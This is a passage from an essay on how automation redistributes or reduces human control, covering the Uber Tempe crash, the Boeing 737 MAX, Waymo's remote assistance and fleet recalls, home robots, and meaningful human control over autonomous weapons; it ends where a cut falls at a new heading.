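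The driver's control depended on whether she was watching the road or relying on the car to warn her. If she had been watching, she had at least five seconds to act, which is longer than the average takeover in the experiments. If she had been waiting for a warning, she had 0.2 seconds, too little time for anyone to do anything useful. She therefore had control only as long as she kept watching, even though the car seldom needed her to intervene and had already driven itself round the same route with her 73 times.

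The crash supports both of the main views about control. The engineers controlled the braking rule, and the managers decided how many people sat in the car, as the redistribution view predicts. But during the second when the car held back its brakes, only the driver could act, and the car had not alerted the driver. A person driving the same Volvo by hand would have had the factory's emergency braking as a backup, so in this respect people had less control over the test car than over an ordinary one.

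The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. The following year a grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

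### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a technological system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the system and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A company may arrange this on purpose, but it can also result from how the system works and how journalists report accidents.

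One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and let more water escape. Backup pipes were no use because somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

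Two weeks later a headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that blaming them drew attention away from the control room's designers, from managers who had put off repairing the blocked pipe, and from regulators who had paid too little attention to valve maintenance. These people also had control, but exercised it earlier and from further away.

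The case fits her idea well because the operators were trying to do their job with misleading instruments. The Tempe crash, which opens Elish's article, is harder to fit. The obvious objection is that the safety driver knew she had a duty to watch the road and broke it by having a television show on her phone. She could have stopped the car at any time by touching the brake. Johnson and Noorman required that a person with a duty to monitor be in a position to carry it out, and in several ways the driver was, with a clear view, working brakes, three weeks' training and only one car to watch.

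Bainbridge's argument weakens this reply but doesn't defeat it. The NTSB described the driver's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A company that puts one person in a car that mostly drives itself should expect that person's attention to drift. If the driver had been gazing at the road with her mind elsewhere, prosecuting her would have been very hard to justify. But she could have chosen not to have a show on her phone, which she knew was against the rules, so it seems fair to give her some of the blame.

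This doesn't show that the Tempe driver received the right amount of blame. Elish's idea is that the operator had little control and took blame that belonged to others. The first part is only partly true of the Tempe driver, but the second is more plausible. The NTSB emphasised her conduct because an attentive driver would probably have prevented the death. According to Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking that Uber had switched off would probably have prevented it too. Different decisions by any of several people would probably have prevented the death, but only the driver was convicted of a crime.

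Prosecutors might answer that criminal law requires an individual whose fault they can prove, and that no single engineer or manager at Uber was as clearly at fault as she was. If so, the problem of many hands helps create the crumple zone. The person in the driving seat is easy to identify and a camera has recorded what she did, whereas an organisation made the decision to remove the second person. Civil courts can spread the blame more widely, as a Florida jury did in 2025 when it held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

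Blaming only the operator can also leave the cause in place, because the next driver will be just as prone to distraction. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018 after the crash, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention in real time, and limited the cars to 25 mph. It also removed the one-second delay and moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The safety driver in the crash could have put her phone away, but she had no authority to order any of these changes.

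## Whether the control that operators and users lose passes to companies

When drivers, pilots or householders lose control of a machine, the company behind it sometimes gains that control, as Uber's changes to its fleet after the Tempe crash suggest. In other cases, no one gains it.

### Control is not a fixed quantity

Control can disappear without passing to anyone else, as money does when a banknote burns. It can also grow without anyone else losing any. An anti-lock system releases and reapplies the brakes faster than a driver could, which lets her steer during an emergency stop. She no longer decides the pressure on each wheel, but she has more control over where the car goes.

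One change to a machine can create some kinds of control and destroy others. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, describe how Wróbel and colleagues reviewed 100 shipping accidents and assessed what might have happened if the ships had been autonomous. Wróbel and colleagues thought fewer ships would have run aground, but that groundings and fires would have done more damage because nobody would have been on board to deal with them. The owner of such a ship might gain control over its course, but the crew's ability to put out an engine-room fire would not pass to the owner or anyone else.

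The redistribution view therefore has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, no control is lost, because somebody else can now control whatever one person no longer can. On the weak version, some control moves to other people and some may disappear. People who hold the reduction view can accept the weak version, so the dispute is about the strong one.

Control can't be measured in units, so we have to test the strong version of the claim one decision at a time. A company has taken over a decision only if it can change what the machine does and knows enough about the situation to have a reason to change it. Designers often lack that knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they settle in advance how an automated system will decide, but rarely see how its decisions affect people, since the effects sometimes appear years later.

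A defender of the strong version could instead make the weaker claim that the gains in control outweigh the losses. That claim is more plausible, but it needs evidence about results, such as accident rates, and a judgement about which results matter most.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. In some conditions the engines tended to push the nose up, which can make an aircraft stall. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS brought it down, without any command from the pilots, by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

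In October 2018, a faulty reading from that sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots brought the nose back up and the software pushed it down again, more than 20 times, until the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after another faulty reading. The two crashes killed 346 people. Calvert and colleagues list the causes as sensor faults, poor design and testing, and pilots who didn't understand the system or know it was there.

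Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and told airlines about it only after the Lion Air crash. A 2020 investigation by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had strong financial reasons to keep pilot training short. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew the 737 needed simulator training for the MAX.

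The pilots still had some physical control, because two switches in the cockpit could cut the power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. Calvert and colleagues distinguish operational control, the ability to work a vehicle's controls, from meaningful control, which people may lack in an emergency even with the controls in front of them. The Lion Air crew that crashed fits this description, since they had the switches but did not know what was causing the problem.

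Information alone would not have been enough, though. Boeing had told airlines how to respond before the Ethiopian flight, and the crew did use the switches. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently couldn't turn the stabiliser's manual wheel. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing's designers held some of the control that the pilots lacked. They decided how many sensors MCAS would use, how far it could move the stabiliser and whether it could act repeatedly, and the company decided what to tell pilots. Boeing could have made each of these decisions differently, and later did. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts once for each high-nose event, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

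But the designers did not control what MCAS did during the two flights. No engineer at Boeing knew that a sensor had failed, and none could have intervened. The software followed the designers' rule, but the result went against Boeing's aims as well as the pilots', because Boeing wanted to prevent stalls and neither aircraft was stalling when MCAS pushed its nose down.

Boeing had relied on pilots to catch the software's mistakes, but the pilots did not know that the software existed. According to the House committee, the company expected them to recognise and counter an unwanted activation within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. The control that the pilots lost in those minutes did not pass to Boeing, and nobody had enough control over the nose to save the aircraft.

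This refutes the strong version of the redistribution view, at least as a claim about every decision. Boeing can still be responsible for creating a situation that it could no longer control. The crashes also don't show that automating aircraft generally reduces human control. Calvert and colleagues report 1.08 accidents per million flights for crewed aviation, which they credit partly to airlines and manufacturers automating gradually, in collaboration with pilots, and reporting incidents systematically. They also cite studies from 2013 and 2014 that put the accident rate of uncrewed aircraft at about 100 times that of piloted general aviation. They attribute this mainly to badly designed control systems and displays. Uncrewed aircraft differ from crewed ones in many other ways, but these figures suggest that how much control people keep depends heavily on how the automation is designed.

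### What a taxi company's remote staff can do

Boeing sold its aircraft to airlines, which employed the pilots. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, develops the driving software, owns the cars and runs the service. Control should therefore be most likely to pass to the company in Waymo's case.

Waymo employs people to help its cars from a distance. It describes their work in *Advice, not control* (2026) and in a longer letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry. The company says it has never used remote driving. Its remote assistants don't watch the cars and can advise a car only after the car's software sends a request.

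| Situation | What remote staff do | What the car's software does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | Nothing | Drives |
| A scene the software can't interpret | Answer its question | Often settles the matter before the answer arrives |
| An obstacle in the road | Suggest a path | Follows the path or rejects it |
| An imminent collision | Nothing | Brakes or takes other evasive action |
| After a collision | Deal with police, riders and towing | Looks for a safe place to pull over |
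| A car stopped in a fast lane beside the shoulder | Can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, though by February 2026 they had done so only in training | Moves at a fixed steering angle |

A crash in January 2026 fits this description. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked without any input from a remote assistant but hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

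Other companies divide the work differently. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car, but only from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. They can connect to a car only when Tesla's software assigns them to it. Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, leaves every movement to the car, and says it will make fewer taxis available if its remote staff are overstretched.

In February 2026 Waymo had more than 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. That is roughly 43 cars per assistant, including cars that were parked or charging. Nobody could watch that many cars at once, but Waymo doesn't ask its assistants to, so the ratio is less alarming than it would be if their job were to spot danger.

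We can't learn much from the number of cars per remote worker without knowing how often the cars need help. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose this, according to his office's critical March 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argued that people would learn little about its software from the number of requests, because the software resolves the vast majority of them before anyone answers. That objection is reasonable, but Markey had also asked in what proportion of sessions human input changed the car's plan, and Waymo withheld that figure as a trade secret. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the driving still depends on people.

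### A wrong answer from Michigan

Remote staff who can influence a car may still know less about its surroundings than a driver would. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. The car's software prompted remote assistance to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

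Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB's preliminary account does not yet explain the mistake. Markey's office used the incident to question all seven companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The criticism is fair. Software can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way, but it is much harder for it to reject an answer when it sent the question because it couldn't interpret what it detected.

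Markey's office also wondered whether the assistant held a US driving licence. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local licence. But this assistant was in Michigan, so employing staff overseas is unlikely to explain the error.

Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, even though their drivers could see it for themselves. Being at the scene gives a person better information but doesn't guarantee that she will act on it. Even so, Waymo's arrangement removed the possibility that someone in the car would both see the lights and be able to brake. The company gained a way to help its car from 1,000 miles away, but on this occasion the help made things worse.

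### One update for thousands of cars

Waymo's greatest gain in control is over the fleet as a whole, because one update can change the rule that every car follows.

It had used this power on the school-bus problem before the January incident. Waymo described the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses. In August 2025 it released software that predicted other road users' behavior in a new way. After this change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, and would then drive on to get out of its way.

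| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases the new software |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives it |
| 22 September | A car passes a school bus, in the first case Waymo later linked to the fault |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release |
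| 5 to 17 November | All 3,067 affected cars receive the correction |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a formal recall |

By the time Waymo decided on a recall, the cars already had the new software. Waymo owned all the cars, so no individual owners had to take them to a garage. Boeing's redesign of MCAS, by contrast, kept the 737 MAX out of service in the US for 20 months, although an airliner also needs far more testing and approval than a taxi.

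But a fleet update had also triggered the fault. Waymo had not intended its cars to pass school buses, and the engineers who changed the prediction method evidently did not foresee this. For about six weeks after the first known case, the affected cars could repeat the mistake. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

Shared software can make cars fail together, which human drivers seldom do. In 2026 Waymo recalled its fleet because a car might drive at speed into a motorway construction zone, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The car might fail to recognise the zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The Washington Times (2026) reported that on one day in May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that closed a lane. Human drivers ignore cones too, but they make separate mistakes, so correcting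 one driver wouldn't correct the others, whereas one good update could correct every Waymo car.

The company can also restrict where its cars go before it knows how to fix them. On 20 April 2026, an empty car failed to stop at a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed the maps for all 3,791 affected cars the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). NHTSA recorded these measures as an interim remedy because Waymo was still developing a permanent one. This control over deployment let Waymo act within a day, faster than any road authority could keep thousands of private motorists out of floodwater.

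Public authorities have also gained some of this power. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 after a series of incidents in construction zones. Waymo then suspended freeway trips across the US. A regulator would have had to find and punish thousands of human drivers one by one to stop them from making the same error.

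But controlling the whole fleet doesn't guarantee that a correction will work. In the same month, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's 2025 update had failed to stop its cars from passing school buses. Most of the violations under investigation happened after the company said it had installed the update, though some may have a different cause, such as the assistant's wrong answer in Austin. A company can send a new rule to every car much faster than it can find out whether the rule is right.

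Waymo knows things that no individual driver could because it can compare thousands of trips, and its own monitoring, not a police citation, identified the first school-bus case. But it lacks a person at the scene who can cope with something unusual and be sure of acting in time. One of the recalls in November followed a collision in which a car was following a police officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. A human driver could have waited or leaned out of the window to ask, while Waymo's engineers could only change the software afterwards.

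A defender of redistribution can still argue that the gains outweigh the losses. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. If the figure is right, people acting through the company have gained a great deal of control over whether passengers and pedestrians are seriously hurt. But the figure is the company's own, and it leaves out other aims people have on the road, such as getting cars to wait for school buses. It supports the claim that control has increased overall in one important respect, but not the stronger claim that nobody has lost any control.

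### How much control people want over a home robot

A taxi passenger gives up control only for the length of a trip, but a home robot may stay for years. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites research linking older people's feeling of control over their lives to better physical and mental health. A robot that helped with the housework but made an older owner feel powerless might therefore do her some harm.

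Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether this feeling depends on the robot acting by itself or on who is behind it. They showed 21 people a 90-second video of a real home robot, the Stretch, doing household tasks. Participants then read descriptions of four ways of running it. For each, they answered six questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about matters such as control, predictability and responsibility. The researchers averaged the answers into a score for sense of agency, meaning a person's feeling of control over her actions and their consequences, and fitted a statistical model. Leaving out the effect of trust, the model is

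score = 3.365 − 0.865A − 1.996T + 0.980AT

where A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 if a person steers it, and T is 1 if a third party programs or steers it and 0 if the user does.

| Who is behind the robot | A | T | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it by demonstration, then it acts alone | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs it, then it acts alone | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
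| A hired professional steers it remotely | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |

Involving a third party lowered the score much more than autonomy did. When a third party was involved, autonomy made little difference, because its two terms in the model nearly cancel out (−0.865 + 0.980 = 0.115). The model adds 1.25 for people who said they trusted the third party, which raises the professionally steered robot's score to 2.6, about the same as that of the robot the user had taught. These results fit the weak version of the redistribution view well, because participants seemed less troubled by a robot acting by itself than by control going to somebody else.

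But the descriptions of the robots make that reading less certain. The robot that learned from its user came with a controller, so she could take over if she disliked what it was doing. The manufacturer's robot was described without a controller and could start chores without an order. Participants may have preferred the taught robot because they could override it, or because it didn't act on its own initiative, rather than because they had programmed it.

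Participants also ranked the four arrangements for various household tasks, and the researchers analysed six of these tasks. For watering plants and fetching the post, participants mostly preferred one of the two autonomous robots. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, their most common first choice was the robot they steered themselves. Some liked a professional as the second-best option, and one compared this to hiring a pet sitter. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching medicine after surgery, participants overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the manufacturer's robot last.

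The sample was small and narrow. The researchers recruited all 21 participants at one American university. Eighteen were women, and everyone was between 18 and 34. None of them used the robot in the study, and it did not focus on people with physical disabilities, who may have the most to gain from one. Someone who can't lift a pan might prefer a robot that cooks by itself to one she has to steer through every step. Yang and colleagues also measured a feeling of control, which can differ from actual control, as it did for the drivers in the simulator who felt more in control when they reacted slowly. A person may feel in charge of a robot she has taught and still be unable to predict what it will do when she moves the furniture.

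### When the company can see in, or switch the robot off

Professional remote operators for home robots now exist. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. If NEO can't do a chore by itself, its owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee looks through its cameras and steers it. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the robot that month, an employee steered it for every chore.

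In this case, the employee gains direct control and can see the room, so she can still react to a glass on the edge of a table. But the owner has let a stranger see inside the home. 1X said that owners would have to approve each session and could mark parts of the home as off limits. These safeguards are useful if the owner can check that they work. The company also gains recordings that it can use to train NEO to work alone, so the employee's direct control may eventually give way to control by design.

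More than a third of Yang and colleagues' participants anticipated this problem, raising concerns about security or trust even when the task was only watering plants or fetching the post. Some worried about a stranger seeing their packages and address. Some also said that choosing to buy and use a robot would make them feel more in control. That choice is a real form of control, like a company's decision to deploy a machine, but it gives the owner less control after the purchase if the robot depends on its maker's computers.

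Owners of Jibo, a small talking home robot that sold for about $900, discovered this in 2019, when their robots announced that the servers they relied on would soon shut down. Owners of Moxie, an $800 robot that talked with children to help them develop social skills, faced a similar problem in December 2024, when its maker, Embodied, said it was closing after a funding round fell through. Moxie couldn't hold a conversation without the company's servers, so parents had to explain to their children why it would stop talking.

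While Embodied was in business, it held control that the owner of an ordinary toy would have. It could change what every Moxie robot said, and only Embodied could keep the robots working. When the company ran out of money, it could no longer pay for the servers and lost this control, but the owners did not regain it. Embodied knew what closing the servers would do to the families but had no means to prevent it.

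The loss was avoidable, because Embodied had chosen to make the robot depend on the company's servers. Before it closed, Embodied released software that let owners run Moxie from their own computer. This gave some families back a robot they had already paid for, but only if someone in the house could set up a server.

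## Whether control exercised in advance is enough: autonomous weapons

Waymo could correct its cars' software after one of them passed a school bus, but correcting a weapon's software cannot help the people it has already hit. Any control meant to protect them must come before the attack. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People may plan its use in great detail but take no part in the strike itself.

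In an invented example, an air force launches a drone to destroy an enemy's air-defence radars. The drone circles for six hours over a square 20 kilometres across and attacks anything that emits the right kind of radar signal. Officers chose the area, the duration and the type of target, and lawyers approved all three, but nobody decides to hit a particular radar at a particular moment. The dispute is whether the control the officers exercised in advance is enough.

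Armed forces have long used autonomous weapons for defence, such as the Phalanx gun that protects warships from missiles. Their use in attack is less clear. Heller (2023) writes that outsiders cannot be sure whether the Lancet and Punisher drones in the war in Ukraine have ever operated fully autonomously, because a human normally supervises their missions.

### Who decides what in a planned strike

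The strongest argument for advance control comes from how armed forces already choose targets. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) draws on military courses, war games and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. It describes a process that starts when the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, decides to intervene and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. Six phases follow, and they can overlap.

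| Phase | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | Political guidance becomes a list of military tasks | The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, with the commanders of the land, sea, air and special forces |
| 2. Target development | Staff analyse, check, nominate and rank targets | Intelligence staff and advisers prepare the list; the joint force commander approves it |
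| 3. Capabilities | Staff match a weapon to each target and estimate the harm to civilians | Specialists recommend; the commander weighs the harm against the military advantage |
| 4. Assignment | Each target goes to a particular force | The joint force commander |
| 5. Mission | Detailed planning, then the attack | The commander of that force, the planners and the crew |
| 6. Assessment | People check what the attack did and whether it was lawful | The crew report first, and others may gather more evidence |

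Ekelhof pays most attention to the second phase, which can take months. Staff check that the intelligence is right and that the target does what they think it does. They ask whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law, how many civilians it might harm, and what would happen if they left the target alone. Legal and political advisers discuss the results with the commander, who can approve the target, reject it or ask for more intelligence. People therefore select the target before anyone launches a weapon, and often before anyone considers which weapon to use.

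By the fifth phase, the pilot may have little left to decide. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. The pilot loads the coordinates and flies within range. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot probably never sees the compound or anyone near it, and makes no legal assessment. Ekelhof concludes that control over the strike is "distributed" among many people, as it was before anyone worried about autonomous weapons.

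Ekelhof is right that the person who releases a weapon may have only a small share of the control over it, but the comparison with an autonomous weapon is imperfect. In the F-16 example, somebody studied that compound and approved an attack on it, whereas in the drone example the officers approve a description and software identifies the objects that fit. Part of the second phase, the part Ekelhof considers critical, has moved from the intelligence staff to the machine. The people who chose the description and tested the software have gained some influence over which radars the drone hits, but none of them has looked at a particular radar and its surroundings.

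Ekelhof accepts that autonomy could lead to an unacceptable loss of control but denies that this is inevitable. She worries more about software in the earlier phases of targeting than about the weapon. The US military set up Project Maven in 2017 to have software sort through drone footage, because analysts could process only 10 to 15% of it. A program that selects which footage an analyst sees, or labels a person in it as hostile, can influence the target list. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) reports that the US now uses the Maven Smart System to manage and automate parts of its targeting work, and that Israel keeps databases of thousands of targets ready before a conflict begins. If a commander approves a list that software compiled, and nobody has time to check it, the planners are in much the same position as a supervisor who approves a decision without reviewing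 it.

### Schulzke's argument from the chain of command

Sharing control among many people could also leave nobody answerable. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that armed forces have already solved this problem. He is replying to Sparrow, who argued that nobody could fairly answer for an autonomous weapon's crimes. Schulzke says a military hierarchy limits its members' autonomy and distributes responsibility between decision-makers at different levels. When an autonomous weapon operates within that hierarchy, its creators and its civilian and military superiors can be responsible for what it does. The drone's designers might answer for how well it recognises radars, the commander for where and when it flew, and ministers for allowing such weapons at all.

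Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, makes the commander's share more definite. The law of war requires the commander to foresee, within reason, what a weapon will do, but it doesn't require the weapon to have intentions. Filler thinks it is wrong to use a weapon in a setting where nobody can reliably understand how it will behave, and that the chain of command that authorises its use there is to blame. Matthias thought unpredictability made it unfair to hold people responsible, whereas Filler treats it as a reason not to launch, and so not as an excuse for a commander who launches anyway.

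Schulzke's argument is weakest where it compares a weapon to a subordinate. A hierarchy constrains soldiers partly because they understand orders, can refuse unlawful ones and fear punishment. A drone is constrained only by its software and its boundaries. We can still use the hierarchy to decide who should be held responsible for the drone, but how well it constrains the drone depends entirely on the limits that people set before launch.

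### What planners can't know before launch

Those limits rest on facts that may change. Ekelhof notes that insurgents may use a hospital as a command centre, but a week later they may have left and local people may have moved back in. Under the law of war, the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage depend on what is happening at the target. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

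Suppose that in the fourth hour of the drone's flight, an enemy crew parks a radar beside a school where displaced families are sheltering. The drone correctly identifies the radar, which is of the permitted type and inside the permitted area, and attacks it. The strike destroys a radar of little value and kills thirty people. Every limit has worked as the officers intended, but no human has weighed the value of destroying this radar against the danger to these families.

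A defender of advance control can reply that the limits were too loose. If surprises of this kind are spread evenly over space and time, the expected number is proportional to the mission's area multiplied by its duration. The original mission covers 400 square kilometres for 6 hours, or 2,400 square-kilometre-hours. A mission covering 4 square kilometres for half an hour comes to 2 square-kilometre-hours, so it would meet on average 1/1,200 as many surprises. Existing weapons carry a similar risk, since an artillery shell can't turn back if a bus appears. *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda, 2015) concludes that armed forces could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they followed steps similar to NATO's and humans decided when and how to use each weapon "given the conditions ruling at the time".

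This reply works for short missions in places that people have just observed, but tight limits remove much of the reason for having the weapon. An air force that already knows a radar is somewhere within 4 square kilometres, and that no civilians are near, may do as well with an ordinary guided missile. The drone is most useful when planners don't know where the radars are, and then they are also less likely to know whether civilians are nearby.

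In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, written for diplomats at the UN talks on these weapons, Roff and Moyes (2016) propose a limit on advance control. They argue that humans have control if the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, if its user has accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings, if somebody can act and intervene in time, and if people are accountable afterwards. They want humans to exercise this control over each attack, so a general at headquarters can't satisfy the requirement by approving a campaign. Under their rule, a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to and makes a fresh legal judgement.

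Under this rule, one approval would probably not cover the drone's whole mission, because strikes on radars several kilometres apart look like separate attacks. But the law doesn't specify how large an area or how long a period one attack can cover. Roff and Moyes warn that armed forces could therefore define an attack more and more broadly. A six-hour hunt might then count as a single attack, and the armed forces could claim that a human had judged it. Requiring human control over each attack is meant to prevent this, but it will work only if governments also agree on what an attack is.

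Roff and Moyes disagree with Ekelhof less than their rule suggests. They too want control to begin with design and training, and they allow a process or another machine to intervene in time if humans are too slow. In a later article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff explains that meaningful human control doesn't require physical control over the weapon and includes the wider structures people create to manage war. She and Moyes differ from Ekelhof mainly in insisting that these structures can't replace a judgement about the particular attack.

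### Whether a human at the end would help

Schwarz (2021), in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that an operator who stays involved until the strike could exercise the control expected of her. People working with computers tend to make quick, automatic judgements and to stop looking for evidence against what the computer recommends. The operator may also have only seconds to decide. If a commander orders a strike, she may know his background and prejudices and have grounds to object, but she can't tell what biases a piece of software has picked up from its data. She might learn the software's weaknesses through long experience, but frequent updates keep changing it.

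Schwarz draws on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did for their tracking and tracing conditions, but she is much more pessimistic. She thinks the conditions for moral agency can't be ensured with autonomous weapons. She still values "meaningful human control" as a legal concept because it helps to resist the drive for full autonomy.

Much of her argument favours control in advance. A planner with two months isn't making a snap judgement, and can test a weapon thoroughly without understanding every step of its software. But her point about opaque data does apply to planners, because an enemy will look for conditions that nobody tested.

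People who have studied recent military operations also doubt that efforts to maintain control should concentrate on the final decision. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, concluded from battlefield experience that a narrow focus on the trigger pull would not adequately protect civilians. It recommended a "safety net" that combines good targeting practice, policy and testing. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a hypothetical strike that kills six noncombatants. In this scenario, the public argues about the operator, but it should also ask about the designers and the campaign planner who authorised the weapon to strike in remote areas.

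### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The system fires missiles from the ground at incoming missiles and aircraft. Its computer classifies whatever the radar detects by features such as speed and flight path. It also sends a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew can set the system to wait for their approval or to fire by itself.

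| | Royal Air Force Tornado | US Navy F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 23 March 2003 | 2 April 2003 |
| What the computer took it for | A missile that homes in on radars | A ballistic missile |
| Who launched | The crew, on the computer's classification | The system, in automatic mode |
| Deaths | Two | One |

The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the computer classified it as a radar-homing missile flying straight at the battery. It did not answer the radio query, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. The designers had written the classification rules to cover radar-homing missiles from all over the world, and the board thought the rules should have been much tighter, to match the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising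 generic threats and had neglected false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was flying nearby. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

In the second case, nobody seems to have decided to fire. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer who believed a ballistic missile was approaching ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

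In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. That design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Under those conditions, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If it mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms over the whole war alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the apparent missiles would be friendly aircraft. The board also criticised the unreliable identification equipment and poor information sharing between units, and it wanted crews to have more involvement and control.

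The official findings give some support to both sides. Better control before the war could have addressed much of what went wrong. Designers could have written narrower rules, commanders could have delayed relying on a battery without its communications equipment, and the army could have trained crews to expect false alarms. But the Tornado's classification was wrong because of facts that emerged only in the final minute, and the people who could have held fire had too little information to recognize the error. With a full, shared picture of the air traffic, the same crew might have had real control in that minute.

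Ekelhof excludes Patriot and similar defensive systems from her analysis because nobody goes through six phases of planning in self-defence. The exclusion is reasonable, but it limits the scope of her argument. Her account of distributed control fits planned strikes best and leaves out the weapons with the longest record of firing by themselves. For those weapons, advance control consists mostly of classification rules, operating modes and training.

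### What governments require

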